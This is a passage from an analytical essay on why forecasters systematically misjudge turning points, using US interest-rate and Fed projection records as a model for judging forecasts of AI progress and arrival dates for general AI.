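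Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, offer another explanation in which forecasters can be rational. Tests of forecasts usually assume that forecasters already know the process that generates interest rates. In reality they have to learn it from past data, which can take a very long time.

In their model, the interest rate is the sum of a trend, whose changes are permanent, and a cycle, whose changes fade. Forecasters don't know how much of each surprise is permanent or how quickly the rest fades. If a share ρ of the cycle survives each quarter, the forecast for h quarters ahead is

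trend + ρ^h × cycle

Suppose the rate has fallen to 3 percent and forecasters think the trend is 5 percent. With a ρ of 0.76, they expect two thirds of the gap to close within a year and forecast 4.33 percent. With a ρ of 0.95, they forecast 3.37 percent. If low rates last longer than the forecasters with a ρ of 0.76 expect, their forecasts will be about a point too high, quarter after quarter.

Farmer and colleagues started their imaginary forecasters in 1951, when the Fed regained its independence from the Treasury. The forecasters initially believed that ρ was around 0.76 and that only about 9 percent of the variance of surprises was permanent. As actual interest rates came in, they revised these beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. After 1981, their year-ahead forecasts were too high by 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.70 in the real survey.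 Their errors also came in runs, as the real ones did. The model reproduced much of the evidence against the expectations hypothesis without a changing term premium.

This match is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and colleagues chose the starting beliefs that best reproduced the real errors. They argue that these beliefs were reasonable in 1951, since the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history and British long-term government bonds had not yielded more than 6 percent since records began in 1727. Nobody had seen anything like the rise in rates that peaked in the early 1980s or the long fall that followed.

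Simulations provide better evidence that learning can be this slow, because their true values are known. Farmer and colleagues generated 500 artificial histories of almost 70 years each, with a true ρ of 0.95 and 30 percent of the variance permanent. Simulated forecasters who started out expecting too little persistence were still far from the truth at the end, and made the same kinds of errors as real forecasters. Those whose starting beliefs were centred on the truth made almost no systematic errors. In separate histories with very low persistence (a ρ of 0.1 and 1 percent of the variance permanent), forecasters who started out expecting too much made the opposite errors.

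Learning is slow because each quarter's data contains very little information about what happens over decades, and because the data can't easily show whether a rate that stays low reflects a slowly fading cycle or a change in the trend. When Farmer and colleagues removed a change in the trend as a possible explanation, learning about ρ was much faster, but it still took decades. Learning would be quick for something that repeats often, like the weather over a year.

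These forecasters couldn't have corrected the bias by studying their past errors, because they already made the best use of all the data. Vaguer starting beliefs brought the forecasts closer to predicting no change but left the RMSE almost the same.

Real forecasters seem to revise their long-run views. *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual forecasts behind Blue Chip's long-range averages for 1998 to 2016. The forecasters changed their long-run forecasts often, and when they changed a short-run forecast they tended to change the long-run one too. This fits a model in which people try to separate trend from cycle. It also means the average that forecasters lean toward moves, though perhaps not quickly enough.

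### Do forecasters react too little or too much?

The other main explanations blame how forecasters handle news. Economists test these by comparing forecast errors with forecast revisions, a method that Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, made popular. The test estimates

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast for the same date)

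Suppose that whenever a panel raises its forecast by 0.3 points, the outcome is 0.2 points above the new forecast. Then b is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and the panel reacts too little to news. A negative b means the panel reacts too much. If b is zero, revisions don't help predict forecast errors, which is what we would expect if forecasters know how the world works and use all the available information.

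A positive b doesn't have to mean that anyone is irrational. Imagine that each quarter a share λ of forecasters doesn't look at the news and repeats its old forecast, while everyone else updates perfectly. The panel's average is then

average forecast = (1 − λ) × informed forecast + λ × previous average

If the informed forecast rises by one point, the average rises by 1 − λ, which leaves it λ points short of the informed forecast. The shortfall divided by the revision is λ/(1 − λ), which equals b. For forecasts of US inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2, which makes λ about 0.55. On this reading, a forecaster updates every six or seven months on average.

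This story shouldn't be taken literally, because professional forecasters read the news every day. A second version assumes that they always pay attention but see only noisy signs of the state of the economy, so they sensibly adjust their forecasts only part of the way each time. It leads to the same equation. In the 2010 version of their paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found some support for it. Forecasts adjusted faster in recessions and after 11 September 2001, when the news was impossible to miss. They also found similar results for academics, banks and other businesses, which makes it unlikely that forecasters were hiding their true views for strategic reasons.

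If the information explanation is right and each forecaster is rational, an individual's revisions shouldn't predict that person's own errors, even though the panel's average revisions predict its average errors. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, using individual forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip. They found that for most economic variables, individuals revise their forecasts too much in response to news, while the panel's average forecast moves too little.

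Individual forecasters can overreact to news even when their average forecast underreacts. In Bordalo and colleagues' theory, each forecaster sees a different piece of the news and reacts to it about 50 percent more strongly than is justified. But nobody reacts to the pieces that only others have seen, so the average can still move less than it should.

The results for interest rates depend on the maturity of the debt. The table gives estimates of b for forecasts made one year ahead or slightly less. The third column pools all the individual forecasts.

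| Interest rate | b, panel average | b, individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate (Blue Chip) | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 3-month Treasury bill (Survey of Professional Forecasters) | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 5-year Treasury yield (Blue Chip) | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| 10-year Treasury yield (Survey of Professional Forecasters) | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| High-grade corporate bonds (Survey of Professional Forecasters) | −0.01 | −0.22 |

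For short-term rates, both the panel's average forecast and the individual forecasters react too little to news. Bordalo and colleagues admit that their theory can't explain this. For longer-term rates, individuals react slightly too much and the average reacts about right. Their behavioural theory therefore works best for longer-term rates, where forecasts lean least toward an average, and fails for the short-term rates studied by Goodhart and Lim, and by Farmer and colleagues.

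The economist Jeff Fuhrer provides more support for the idea that people underreact because of an anchor. In two surveys of professionals and one of consumers, Fuhrer found that individual respondents underreacted to new information and that their expectations appeared to anchor to the long-run average or some other prominent number. Bordalo and colleagues instead found widespread individual overreaction, though both studies used the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

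The estimates also change over time. Frydman and Tabor (2025), summarised in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, split the record of US inflation forecasts into three periods and estimated b at about 1.1 in the 1970s and 0.07 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) between 1980 and 2019. It was positive again in 2020–21, but that period has only eight observations. So the best-known evidence of underreaction comes mostly from one decade. This doesn't carry over directly to interest rates, because Farmer and colleagues found clear underreaction in forecasts of the Treasury bill rate after 1981. An earlier version of the regime paper by Hajdini and Kurmann (2022) found similar waves of overreaction and underreaction in forecasts of several economic variables, as their theory predicts.

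Crump and colleagues add that the test treats each variable separately. The forecasters they studied changed their view of one variable when news arrived about others, so a single value of b may not identify which kind of error they made.

The right correction depends on which explanation is true. If panels are slow to take in news, someone using a panel's short-term rate forecast should add about 0.3 points whenever the panel has just raised it by 0.5. If the lean toward an average reasonably allows for the chance that rates will change direction, adding anything makes the forecast worse on average. If forecasters are still learning how rates behave in the long run, a correction would have worked for decades, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time. The learning explanation fits the evidence on short-term rates best, because it accounts for both the underreaction and the one-sided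 errors after 1981. However, it has an advantage because its starting beliefs were chosen to fit the data.

### An average pace instead of an average level

AI forecasters can lean toward an average pace of progress, such as AI's own pace over many years or the pace at which technologies usually improve, even though AI capabilities have no normal level to return to. For example, nobody expects METR's task time horizon to fall back to an hour.

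The panel that LEAP surveyed in spring 2026 seems to have relied more on the long-run trend than on the faster recent one, since its median forecast for the 80 percent time horizon implied growth at roughly the long-run pace.

The second kind of average may explain why good general forecasters did badly on AI. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and big technological jumps are rare. In Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contests, according to Sarma and colleagues, Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most, while Metaculus and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. One year of surprising results in AI does little to change a base rate taken from other technologies.

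Farmer and colleagues' argument may also apply to AI. Forecasters can see that progress has sped up, but they don't know how much of the speed-up is permanent. The time horizon data begin in 2019 and contain one clear acceleration, which is far less to learn from than 70 years of interest rates. If the speed-up is permanent, a forecaster who started out believing that bursts of progress fade would take a long time to learn this, and their forecasts would be too low in the meantime.

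### Telling a fair allowance from a bias

Forecasters who underestimated AI could also say that they were allowing for a slowdown that might have happened but didn't. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each quarter that progress slows. The chance of eight quarters in a row without a slowdown is 0.9^8, or 43 percent. So two years of forecasts that were slightly too low would not be unusual, even if every forecaster had judged the risk correctly.

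Such a record barely helps to tell a fair forecaster from an overcautious one. If the true chance of a slowdown were only 2 percent a quarter, there would be an 85 percent chance of eight quarters without one. Someone who began by thinking 10 percent and 2 percent equally likely would now favour 2 percent by just two to one. After five years without a slowdown, the odds would be about five to one. The blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes the same point about warnings that haven't come true. Suppose one theory gives a disaster a 2 percent chance each time and another gives it no chance. Someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely would still give the first a 48.5 percent chance of being right after three occasions without a disaster.

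But a fair allowance for a slowdown produces small errors, and the errors in AI forecasts were often large. Suppose the time horizon is doubling every four months, and each quarter there is a 10 percent chance that the pace permanently slows to a doubling every seven months. Over a year, continued fast progress would give 3.0 doublings, and the unbiased forecast is 2.7. Under the same assumptions, a fair forecast for the LEAP question is about 1.9 doublings between April and December. The panel's median was 1.2, roughly what someone certain that the slowdown had already begun would forecast. The four-month pace is an assumption, since METR's estimates mostly refer to the 50 percent time horizon, but a modest error in it would not close the gap.

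The allowance is even smaller if people report their median forecast instead of their average. In the interest rate example, rates have a 66 percent chance of rising for the whole year, so the median forecast is the full rise of 1.00. A fair forecaster who reports medians wouldn't lean at all until the chance of a turn within the year passed 50 percent.

Probability forecasts are more informative than single numbers. Someone who allows fairly for a slowdown still gives continued fast progress a high probability, so the outcome should seldom fall in the extreme tail of their forecast. Outcomes often fell there in Steinhardt's first contest and the 2022 tournament, so the risk of a slowdown doesn't explain why those forecasters thought fast progress so unlikely. The forecasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey look fairer, because participants' ranges contained the benchmark results about as often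 as they should have.

Forecasters who revise in the same direction year after year aren't necessarily biased either. A probability should equal the average of what the forecaster expects to believe later, but the most likely path can still be a slow rise with a small chance of a sudden fall. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to the risk from advanced AI. People who think AI will probably arrive, and would be dangerous if it did, can expect to become more worried before they learn whether they are safe. Carlsmith adds that this expected increase has limits. If the probability is 10 percent today, the chance that it later reaches 30 percent can't be more than one in three, or the average would already be above 10 percent. The chance that it reaches 90 percent is at most one in nine. A forecaster whose small probabilities on AI keep growing ninefold has therefore either been very unlucky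 or started too low.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test wouldn't yet show whether AI forecasters are fair or too cautious. While progress stays fast, even fair forecasters will raise their forecasts and still end up too low, so they will appear to underreact in any sample without a slowdown. The interest rate data contain turns in both directions, so Goodhart and Lim could see that the errors on one side roughly offset the errors on the other. A slowdown in AI would provide the same check. Fair forecasters should then overestimate progress by a lot, while forecasters who had been too cautious might be about right.

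A fair forecaster should also allow for progress speeding up, as it did after 2023. If another speedup is about as likely as a slowdown, the two roughly cancel, and the forecaster has little reason to predict a pace slower than the recent one.

It would help if AI forecasters gave both the pace of progress they expect if nothing changes and the chance each quarter that something does. Goodhart and Lim similarly suggest that central banks publish lopsided ranges for interest rates, showing the most likely outcome separately from the average. Scorers could check the expected pace within months, but checking the quarterly chance of a change would take many years, or many benchmarks whose progress doesn't all depend on the same new models.

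## Forecasts when the regime changes

A regime change is a lasting shift in the process that generates a series, one that makes its past a misleading guide to its future. Forecasters can fail to predict the change and can also be slow to accept it once the evidence is in. Failing to predict it causes one large error and then one large revision, while slow acceptance causes several revisions in the same direction, each too small.

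### Waiting for the first rise, 2009 to 2015

The Fed cut its policy rate almost to zero in December 2008 and did not raise it until December 2015. In between, pollsters kept asking economists when they expected it to rise.

| Forecast made in | Source | Expected first rise | Expected wait (months) | Actual wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | SIFMA panel | Second half of 2010 | 13 to 18 | 78 |
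| February 2010 | Business economists | By August 2010 | Up to 6 | 70 |
| April 2010 | Wall Street Journal panel | November 2010 | 7 | 68 |
| May 2013 | Treasury yields, unadjusted | September 2014 | 16 | 31 |
| September 2013 | Blue Chip panel | Third quarter of 2015 | About 23 | 27 |

*US Economic Outlook Mid-Year 2009* (2009), a survey by the securities industry trade group SIFMA, found that more than three quarters of its panel expected interest rates to rise by the end of 2010. In February 2010, the 56 analysts polled by The Wall Street Journal expected a rise in September. When it polled them again in April, they expected it in November.

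The answer also depended on who the pollsters asked. CNNMoney's *Fed will hike rates* (2009) reported in December that 48 members of the National Association for Business Economics expected no rate change until at least spring 2011. Two months later the association polled 203 members, and most expected a rate rise within six months, according to Total Investor's *Economists* (2010).

A forecaster can be wrong year after year without being careless. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance each quarter that the Fed starts raising rates. The median date, which the rise is as likely to come before as after, is then always about a year away, and it slips by a quarter whenever a quarter passes without a rise. At those odds, the chance of no rise between mid-2009 and mid-2011 was 27 percent, so the early misses could have been bad luck. But the chance of no rise in the 25 quarters that actually passed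 was about 2 percent. Engen, Laubach and Reifschneider (2015) offer a better explanation in *The Macroeconomic Effects of the Federal Reserve's Unconventional Monetary Policies*. They found that the public persistently expected a much faster recovery than the one that came.

According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the Fed began giving its own dates in August 2011, when it said rates would stay exceptionally low at least through mid-2013. It extended the date to late 2014 in January 2012, and to mid-2015 that September. These were minimum periods, and rates stayed low past all three dates.

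Economists' forecasts then became much more accurate. *Expectations for Monetary Policy Liftoff* (Bauer and Rudebusch, 2013) reports that the Blue Chip panel and the dealers who trade directly with the New York Fed both thought the Fed would most likely start raising rates in the third quarter of 2015. Twelve of the 17 Fed policymakers also chose 2015. A Reuters poll the next year gave the same quarter, according to MarketPulse.

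But this forecast was nearly right partly because two errors cancelled. The Fed had said it would keep its rate near zero at least until unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, and Blue Chip's forecasts implied that unemployment would reach that point around mid-2015. It did so in spring 2014, but the Fed then waited more than a year and a half to raise its rate. Economists also expected rates to rise further than they did. In 2014 the Blue Chip median for the last quarter of 2015 was 0.80 percent, and the median dot for the end of that year was 1 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed (2014). The Fed's range at the end of 2015 was 0.25 to 0.50 percent.

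In September 2015, Federal Reserve officials' projections of the federal funds rate at the end of 2017, known as dots, ran as high as 4 percent. *Kocherlakota watch*, a post on the blog The Money Illusion, defended a dot of about 1 percent that other people were laughing at. It attributed the dot to Narayana Kocherlakota of the Minneapolis Fed. The Fed's target range at the end of 2017 was 1.25 to 1.50 percent.

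Bauer and Rudebusch used Treasury yields from the end of May 2013 to estimate the most likely path of the interest rate. It first exceeded 0.25 percent in June 2015, close to the date in the surveys. The path implied directly by the yields crossed that threshold in September 2014, which seemed to show that investors expected a rise even earlier than economists did. They showed that this reading was misleading, because a rate near zero can rise a lot but can hardly fall. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the rate will still be 0.125 percent on some date, and a 30 percent chance that it will be 1 percent. The average is 0.39 percent, which looks like a rise, although the most likely outcome is no change.

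### From zero to above 4 percent, 2021 to 2022

The next error was much larger and in the opposite direction. The table shows successive forecasts of where interest rates would be at the end of 2022. The survey forecasts are for the 3-month Treasury bill, whose rate stays close to the policy rate.

| Forecast made in | Median dot (%) | Survey of economists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
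| March 2021 | 0.1 | – |
| June 2021 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| September 2021 | 0.3 | – |
| December 2021 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| March 2022 | 1.9 | – |
| June 2022 | 3.4 | 2.54 |
| September 2022 | 4.4 | – |
| December 2022 | 4.4 | 4.50 |
| **Outcome** | **4.4** | **about 4.4** |

The later dots come from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) and its reports to Congress, *Part 3* (2022) and *Part 3* (2023). For the first three rows, BNN Bloomberg's *Fed to Hike Rates in 2023 But Dots Won't Show It* and Currency Thoughts' *FOMC Statement and Projections* (2021) show that the median policymaker expected no rise before 2023. The other column comes from the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2021) and its later editions. The survey polls about 20 economists twice a year.

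Market prices were no better at the end of 2021. Policymakers' projections that December showed three quarter-point rises in 2022, and markets had priced in the same number, according to The Conference Board's *FOMC Dec 2021* (2021). Economists polled for Reuters' *Fed to lift rates in Q3 next year* (2021) expected two. The Fed raised its rate by 4.25 percentage points. Even the highest of the 18 policymakers' projections was for a rate of 1.1 percent, so none came within three points of the outcome.

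In June 2021 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, warned that "the dots are not a great forecaster of future rate moves" (quoted in Ritholtz 2023). The economists in the Philadelphia Fed survey of December 2021 may have relied on them anyway. They answered by 1 December, when the latest median dot was still 0.3 percent, and their median forecast was 0.53 percent. This fits Engstrom's finding that private forecasters rely on old dots. By June, the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022) showed that the economists had raised their forecast by two percentage points, but it was still almost two points too low with half a year to go.

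### Missing a shock and accepting it slowly

In early 2021 hardly anyone foresaw the surge in inflation, and it was reasonable to forecast zero rates based on the previous decade. The forecasts of December 2021 are harder to excuse, because policymakers had already seen the shock but misjudged how long it would last. They put inflation for that year at 5.3 percent, but their median forecast for 2022 was 2.6 percent. A year later they estimated 2022 inflation at 5.6 percent, so their forecast had been 3 points too low. Their rate forecast was 3.5 points too low.

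In the same projections, 15 of the 18 policymakers said inflation was more likely to exceed their forecast than to fall short of it. The median dot doesn't reflect this risk, because each policymaker projects the most likely outcome. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also caused some of the later error by pushing up energy and food prices.

Correcting for the usual slowness of forecasting panels roughly separates the two failures. Estimates from private forecasters suggest adding about 0.6 points for every point by which a panel has just raised its forecast of short-term rates. This would have raised the December 2021 dot from 0.9 to about 1.3 percent, still three points too low, and the June 2022 dot from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, almost exactly right. Ordinary slowness therefore explains little of the December error and nearly all of the June error.

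The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) found that policymakers revised their inflation forecasts too slowly both before and after the break. It covered forecasts for each year from 2012 to 2023. The first forecast for each year, made about three years ahead, was always close to the Fed's 2 percent target, and policymakers then revised it mostly in one direction. They lowered the forecasts for 2012 to 2020 by an average of 0.54 percentage points and raised those for 2021 to 2023 by an average of 2.57 percentage points. In both periods, the revisions already made helped predict the remaining error, so larger revisions in the same direction could have improved the forecasts.

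Policymakers assume in both their interest rate and inflation forecasts that the Fed will bring inflation back to 2 percent within a few years. When inflation doesn't return to 2 percent, they revise both forecasts. This assumption made their rate forecasts too high when inflation was low and too low when it was high.

Investors made a similar assumption as rates neared their peak. In December 2022, bond prices implied that the Fed's rate would peak at 4.75 to 5.00 percent and then fall by a full point by early 2024, according to Greenleaf Trust (2022). In early 2024 the rate was 5.25 to 5.50 percent. Something similar happened in 2026. In March, all 19 policymakers thought the rate would end the year within or below its range of 3.50 to 3.75 percent. By June, only nine of the 18 who submitted projections still did, according to Fed Agenda's *Weekly Update*. The Fed raised the range in September.

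### The long-run rate

The level that forecasters expect rates to return to can also change, which is much harder to notice than an inflation surge. When the Fed first published its dots in January 2012, the median policymaker thought its rate would settle at about 4.25 percent in the long run. By June 2019, after mostly downward revisions, the median was 2.5 percent. During 2022, the median dot for the end of that year rose by 3.5 points, but the long-run dot stayed at 2.4 or 2.5, so policymakers treated the inflation as temporary. By the end of 2024, the long-run median had risen to 3.0 percent.

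Nobody can score these long-run dots against an outcome, because they have no target date and economists can only estimate the rate they refer to. The best available evidence of how good the dots were is the direction in which policymakers revised them. A policymaker who had known in 2012 that the estimate would keep falling should have lowered it immediately.

Assuming the wrong long-run level adds little error to a forecast for next quarter, but it can cause most of the error in a forecast for five years ahead. If rates were heading toward 2.5 percent and a forecaster expected 4.25, the forecast would be up to 1.75 points too high once temporary influences had faded. Standard models of Treasury yields hold the long-run level fixed. In a later paper, *Interest Rates under Falling Stars* (2020), Bauer and Rudebusch let both parts of that level, the inflation trend and the long-run real rate,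 drift over time, and long-range forecasts became substantially more accurate.

That result supports forecasting with a moving average level, but the evidence comes mostly from one long decline. A model that follows recent drift will also be late when the drift reverses, as it has since 2020. AI forecasters face the same choice when they decide how much weight to give the long-run pace of progress.

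### The arrival of reasoning models

The clearest break in the recent AI record came in late 2024 with reasoning models, which companies train by trial and error to write out many steps before answering a problem. That December, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from about 2 percent to about 25 percent.

Few people seem to have expected this. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who had looked at some of the hardest problems, expected them to resist AI for at least several years. The first jump didn't prove him wrong, because o3 probably solved mostly the benchmark's easier problems. But by September 2026, less than two years later, the best score was 94 percent.

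The shock came with some warning. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 83 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Anyone forecasting FrontierMath scores that November could have known this. But it was still hard to tell how far skill on exam problems would carry over to research-level ones, and o1 itself did poorly on FrontierMath.

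Some forecasters adjusted very quickly. In AI Digest's survey, the median FrontierMath forecast went from too low to slightly too high as soon as OpenAI announced o3. Policymakers forecasting the 2022 interest rate took a year to make a comparable correction, but the AI Digest respondents had a simpler job because one published score contained most of the new information. More than a year after o3, the LEAP panel was still forecasting roughly the pace of the years before reasoning models.

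A forecaster in January 2025 also couldn't have been sure whether reasoning models had given AI a single jump in ability, after which progress would resume at its old pace, or had raised the pace itself. The two possibilities look the same in the month of the jump but very different two years later. METR's later results favour a faster pace.

### Forecasts of when general AI will arrive

Katja Grace and co-authors have produced the longest series of forecasts for general AI by surveying researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They asked two versions of the question, one about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other about when machines could do this for every occupation, so that all labour could be automated. The table gives the median dates, taken from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* and from Sarma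 and colleagues.

| Survey | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The two questions are nearly the same, but the answers were 69 years apart even in 2023. Most respondents probably had no worked-out view, and their answers depended partly on the wording. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the move from 2060 to 2047. Grace kept the wording the same, so it can't explain that move, but the effect of wording does show how weakly respondents held these dates.

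The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, which Alexander scored in 2023. The 2016 panel did well: six milestones came earlier than the median forecast, six came later or not by the forecast date, and only one result fell outside the researchers' 90 percent ranges. The 2022 panel did badly, with nine milestones coming earlier than forecast, eight of them outside the ranges, and none coming later.

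AI had already reached some of the nine milestones before the survey. A poker program beat champions in 2019, but the 2022 panel's median date for that milestone was 2027. Perhaps the researchers assumed that the survey asked only about milestones not yet reached. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out three months after the survey closed. It met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

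Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task of a given difficulty, whatever year they are asked. Six years after the first survey, the typical forecast date for a milestone was three years later than before. If general AI always seemed about 30 years away, as Charles Platt observed, it would have been six years later.

As with the first rate rise, a forecast date that keeps slipping isn't always a mistake. If the chance of general AI arriving were a constant 2.3 percent a year, the median date would always be 30 years away. But the chance should grow as the technology improves, so a date that keeps slipping while AI gets better suggests that forecasters aren't taking the news into account. For the same reason, a move to an earlier date is more informative than a move to a later one.

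Other forecasters have made larger revisions. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for general AI went from around 50 years away to around five as of 2025, even for a definition that includes robotics. The *AI 2027* team pushed its dates back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces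 AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts refer to somewhat different things, but two well-informed people who had seen the same results still differed by about a decade.

### Whether the revisions are too slow

A long run of revisions toward earlier dates would suggest that each one was too small, but AI forecasts have not moved earlier as consistently as it seems. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers barely changed their date for when AI could do every task, and they delayed their date for every occupation by 26 years. The *AI 2027* group moved its dates both earlier and later within about a year.

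Since 2022, most revisions have been toward earlier dates, and the broad groups have probably been too slow to revise. The best evidence is the 2022 survey, whose respondents gave distant dates for things that AI could already do or was about to do. The 2023 revision is weaker evidence, because an unbiased forecaster would also make a single large change after a surprise like ChatGPT. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also had mostly different respondents. Only about 6 percent of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so the change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys partly reflects who replied.

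We can't yet tell for specialists like Patel and the *AI 2027* group, because they have made few revisions, all in response to the same handful of new models. As with the Fed's long-run dots, we can check their forecasts only by the direction of the revisions.

### How much past regimes help

The Fed has switched between raising and cutting rates many times, so economists have past cases of both regimes to study, and at one point they seemed to be learning from them. Crump, Eusepi and Moench (2011) found in *A Look at the Accuracy of Policy Expectations* that Blue Chip forecasts had become more accurate over time for periods of rising rates, but not for periods of falling rates.

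In 2022 the Fed raised rates faster than it had in four decades. Past cases may have misled people. For years the first rate rise had come later than economists expected and inflation had stayed below target, so in 2021 it was natural to assume that the Fed would wait again.

AI forecasters have even less to learn from, because the measured record contains no clear slowdown. Funding and optimism collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, in what researchers call AI winters, but nobody then kept scored forecasts or a measure like the task time horizon. So AI forecasters can't check how past panels reacted to a slowdown, as economists can with past rate cuts.

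A slowdown is still possible. Trial-and-error training used little computing power at first, so companies could increase it tenfold at a time. Once it takes up a large share of total computing power, it can't grow faster than the total, which depends on money, chips and electricity. Companies or governments could also choose to slow down, as OpenAI did briefly in summer 2026. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, but one might be hard to recognise because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

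The case for further acceleration rests on AI doing more of the research that improves AI. If better models shorten the time needed to build the next ones, the doubling time should keep falling, and past trends would not show this in advance. The main uncertainty is whether research is limited by the supply of skilled work, which AI can expand, or by computing power for experiments, which it can't expand as easily. Patel's and Erdil's dates fit different answers, although Erdil's 20 percent still leaves a substantial chance of a fast outcome.

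Forecasters who can't predict a break can still decide beforehand what would convince them that one has happened. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either event would require revising the assumptions behind later arrival dates. They also think yearly surveys would be too slow if progress were very fast.

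The Fed tried something similar in December 2012, when it replaced its calendar dates with the 6.5 percent unemployment threshold. As unemployment approached that level in March 2014, the Fed dropped the threshold, and it didn't raise rates for another 21 months. The Fed had promised only to wait at least until unemployment reached the threshold, but anyone who had treated it as the trigger for a rise would have been more than a year early.

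## Error ranges built from past misses

A forecaster who can't tell when the next break will come can still say how far off forecasts usually are. The Fed measures how far off forecasters were over the past 20 years and draws a range of that width around the median of its own interest rate projections.

### How the Fed draws its ranges

For interest rates, the method that Reifschneider and Tulip describe works like this:

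1. Collect forecasts of a short-term interest rate for each of the last 20 calendar years, from the Fed's staff, CBO, the White House and the two private surveys. Policymakers only began publishing their own rate projections in 2012, so their record is too short.
2. Group the forecasts by forecast horizon, so that December forecasts for the end of the following year go together.
3. Compute each forecaster's RMSE at each forecast horizon, then average across forecasters.
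4. Add the result to the median dot to get the top of the range, and subtract it to get the bottom.
5. When a new calendar year is complete, add it and drop the oldest one.

Using other people's errors is reasonable because these forecasters were about equally accurate. If the errors are unbiased and follow a normal distribution, 68 percent of outcomes should fall inside the range, 16 percent above it and 16 percent below. The Fed rounds 68 to "about 70" because the estimates are imprecise.

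The ranges are wide. In the March 2019 example from Money and Banking's *Communicating Monetary Policy Uncertainty*, the median dot for the end of 2021 was 2.6 percent and the RMSE was 2.5 points. The Fed was giving a 70 percent chance that the rate would be between 0.1 and 5.1 percent, and its 50 percent range went from 1.0 to 4.2 percent. The post describes this uncertainty as probably far wider than most observers believed, and criticizes the Fed for burying it in minutes released three weeks after the dots. The pandemic then pushed the rate to about 0.1 percent, the bottom of the 70 percent range. By December 2021 the Fed was publishing the ranges on the same day as the dots.

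Instead of using past errors, the Fed could simulate a model of the economy many times or ask policymakers how sure they are, but Reifschneider and Tulip see problems with both. Economists build their models after seeing what happened, so simulations tend to understate uncertainty. People's own estimates of uncertainty are usually too narrow as well, even when they are experts or have been warned about overconfidence. Past errors, by contrast, come from real forecasters who had only the information available at the time.

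### How the method did before 2022

Reifschneider and Tulip checked how often the 3-month Treasury bill rate fell within one root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the forecast. The table covers 1996 to 2015. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high.

| Quarters ahead | Average error (points) | Outcomes inside the range | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.28 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
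| 4 | +0.58 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 8 | +0.89 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 13 | +1.80 | 55% | 45% | 0% |

The ranges contained enough of the outcomes up to two years ahead, but every outcome that fell outside was below the range. More than three years ahead, nearly half of the outcomes fell below the range and 55 percent fell inside it. The data contain so few separate periods that even 55 percent is not significantly different from the 68 percent the ranges were meant to contain.

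The Fed could have moved the whole range down to correct for this bias. Reifschneider and Tulip argued against assuming that the bias would continue, because forecasters should learn from experience. Part of the bias probably came from a fall in the long-run interest rate that was hard to notice at the time, and the Blue Chip panel had already lowered its long-run forecasts a lot. Reifschneider and Tulip also thought that misses as large as those after the financial crisis were unlikely to happen again while rates stayed low. A lower range would have done better on the next big miss, in 2020, when the pandemic pushed the rate far below forecasts, but worse on the one after that, in 2022, when the rate rose far above them.

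### The 2022 miss

In December 2021 the Federal Reserve published the medians and ranges in this table. The outcomes are the midpoints of its target range at the end of each year.

| End of | Median dot (%) | Published range (%) | Outcome (%) | RMSE (points) | Miss in RMSEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 | 0 to 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 0 to 3.7 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 0 to 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

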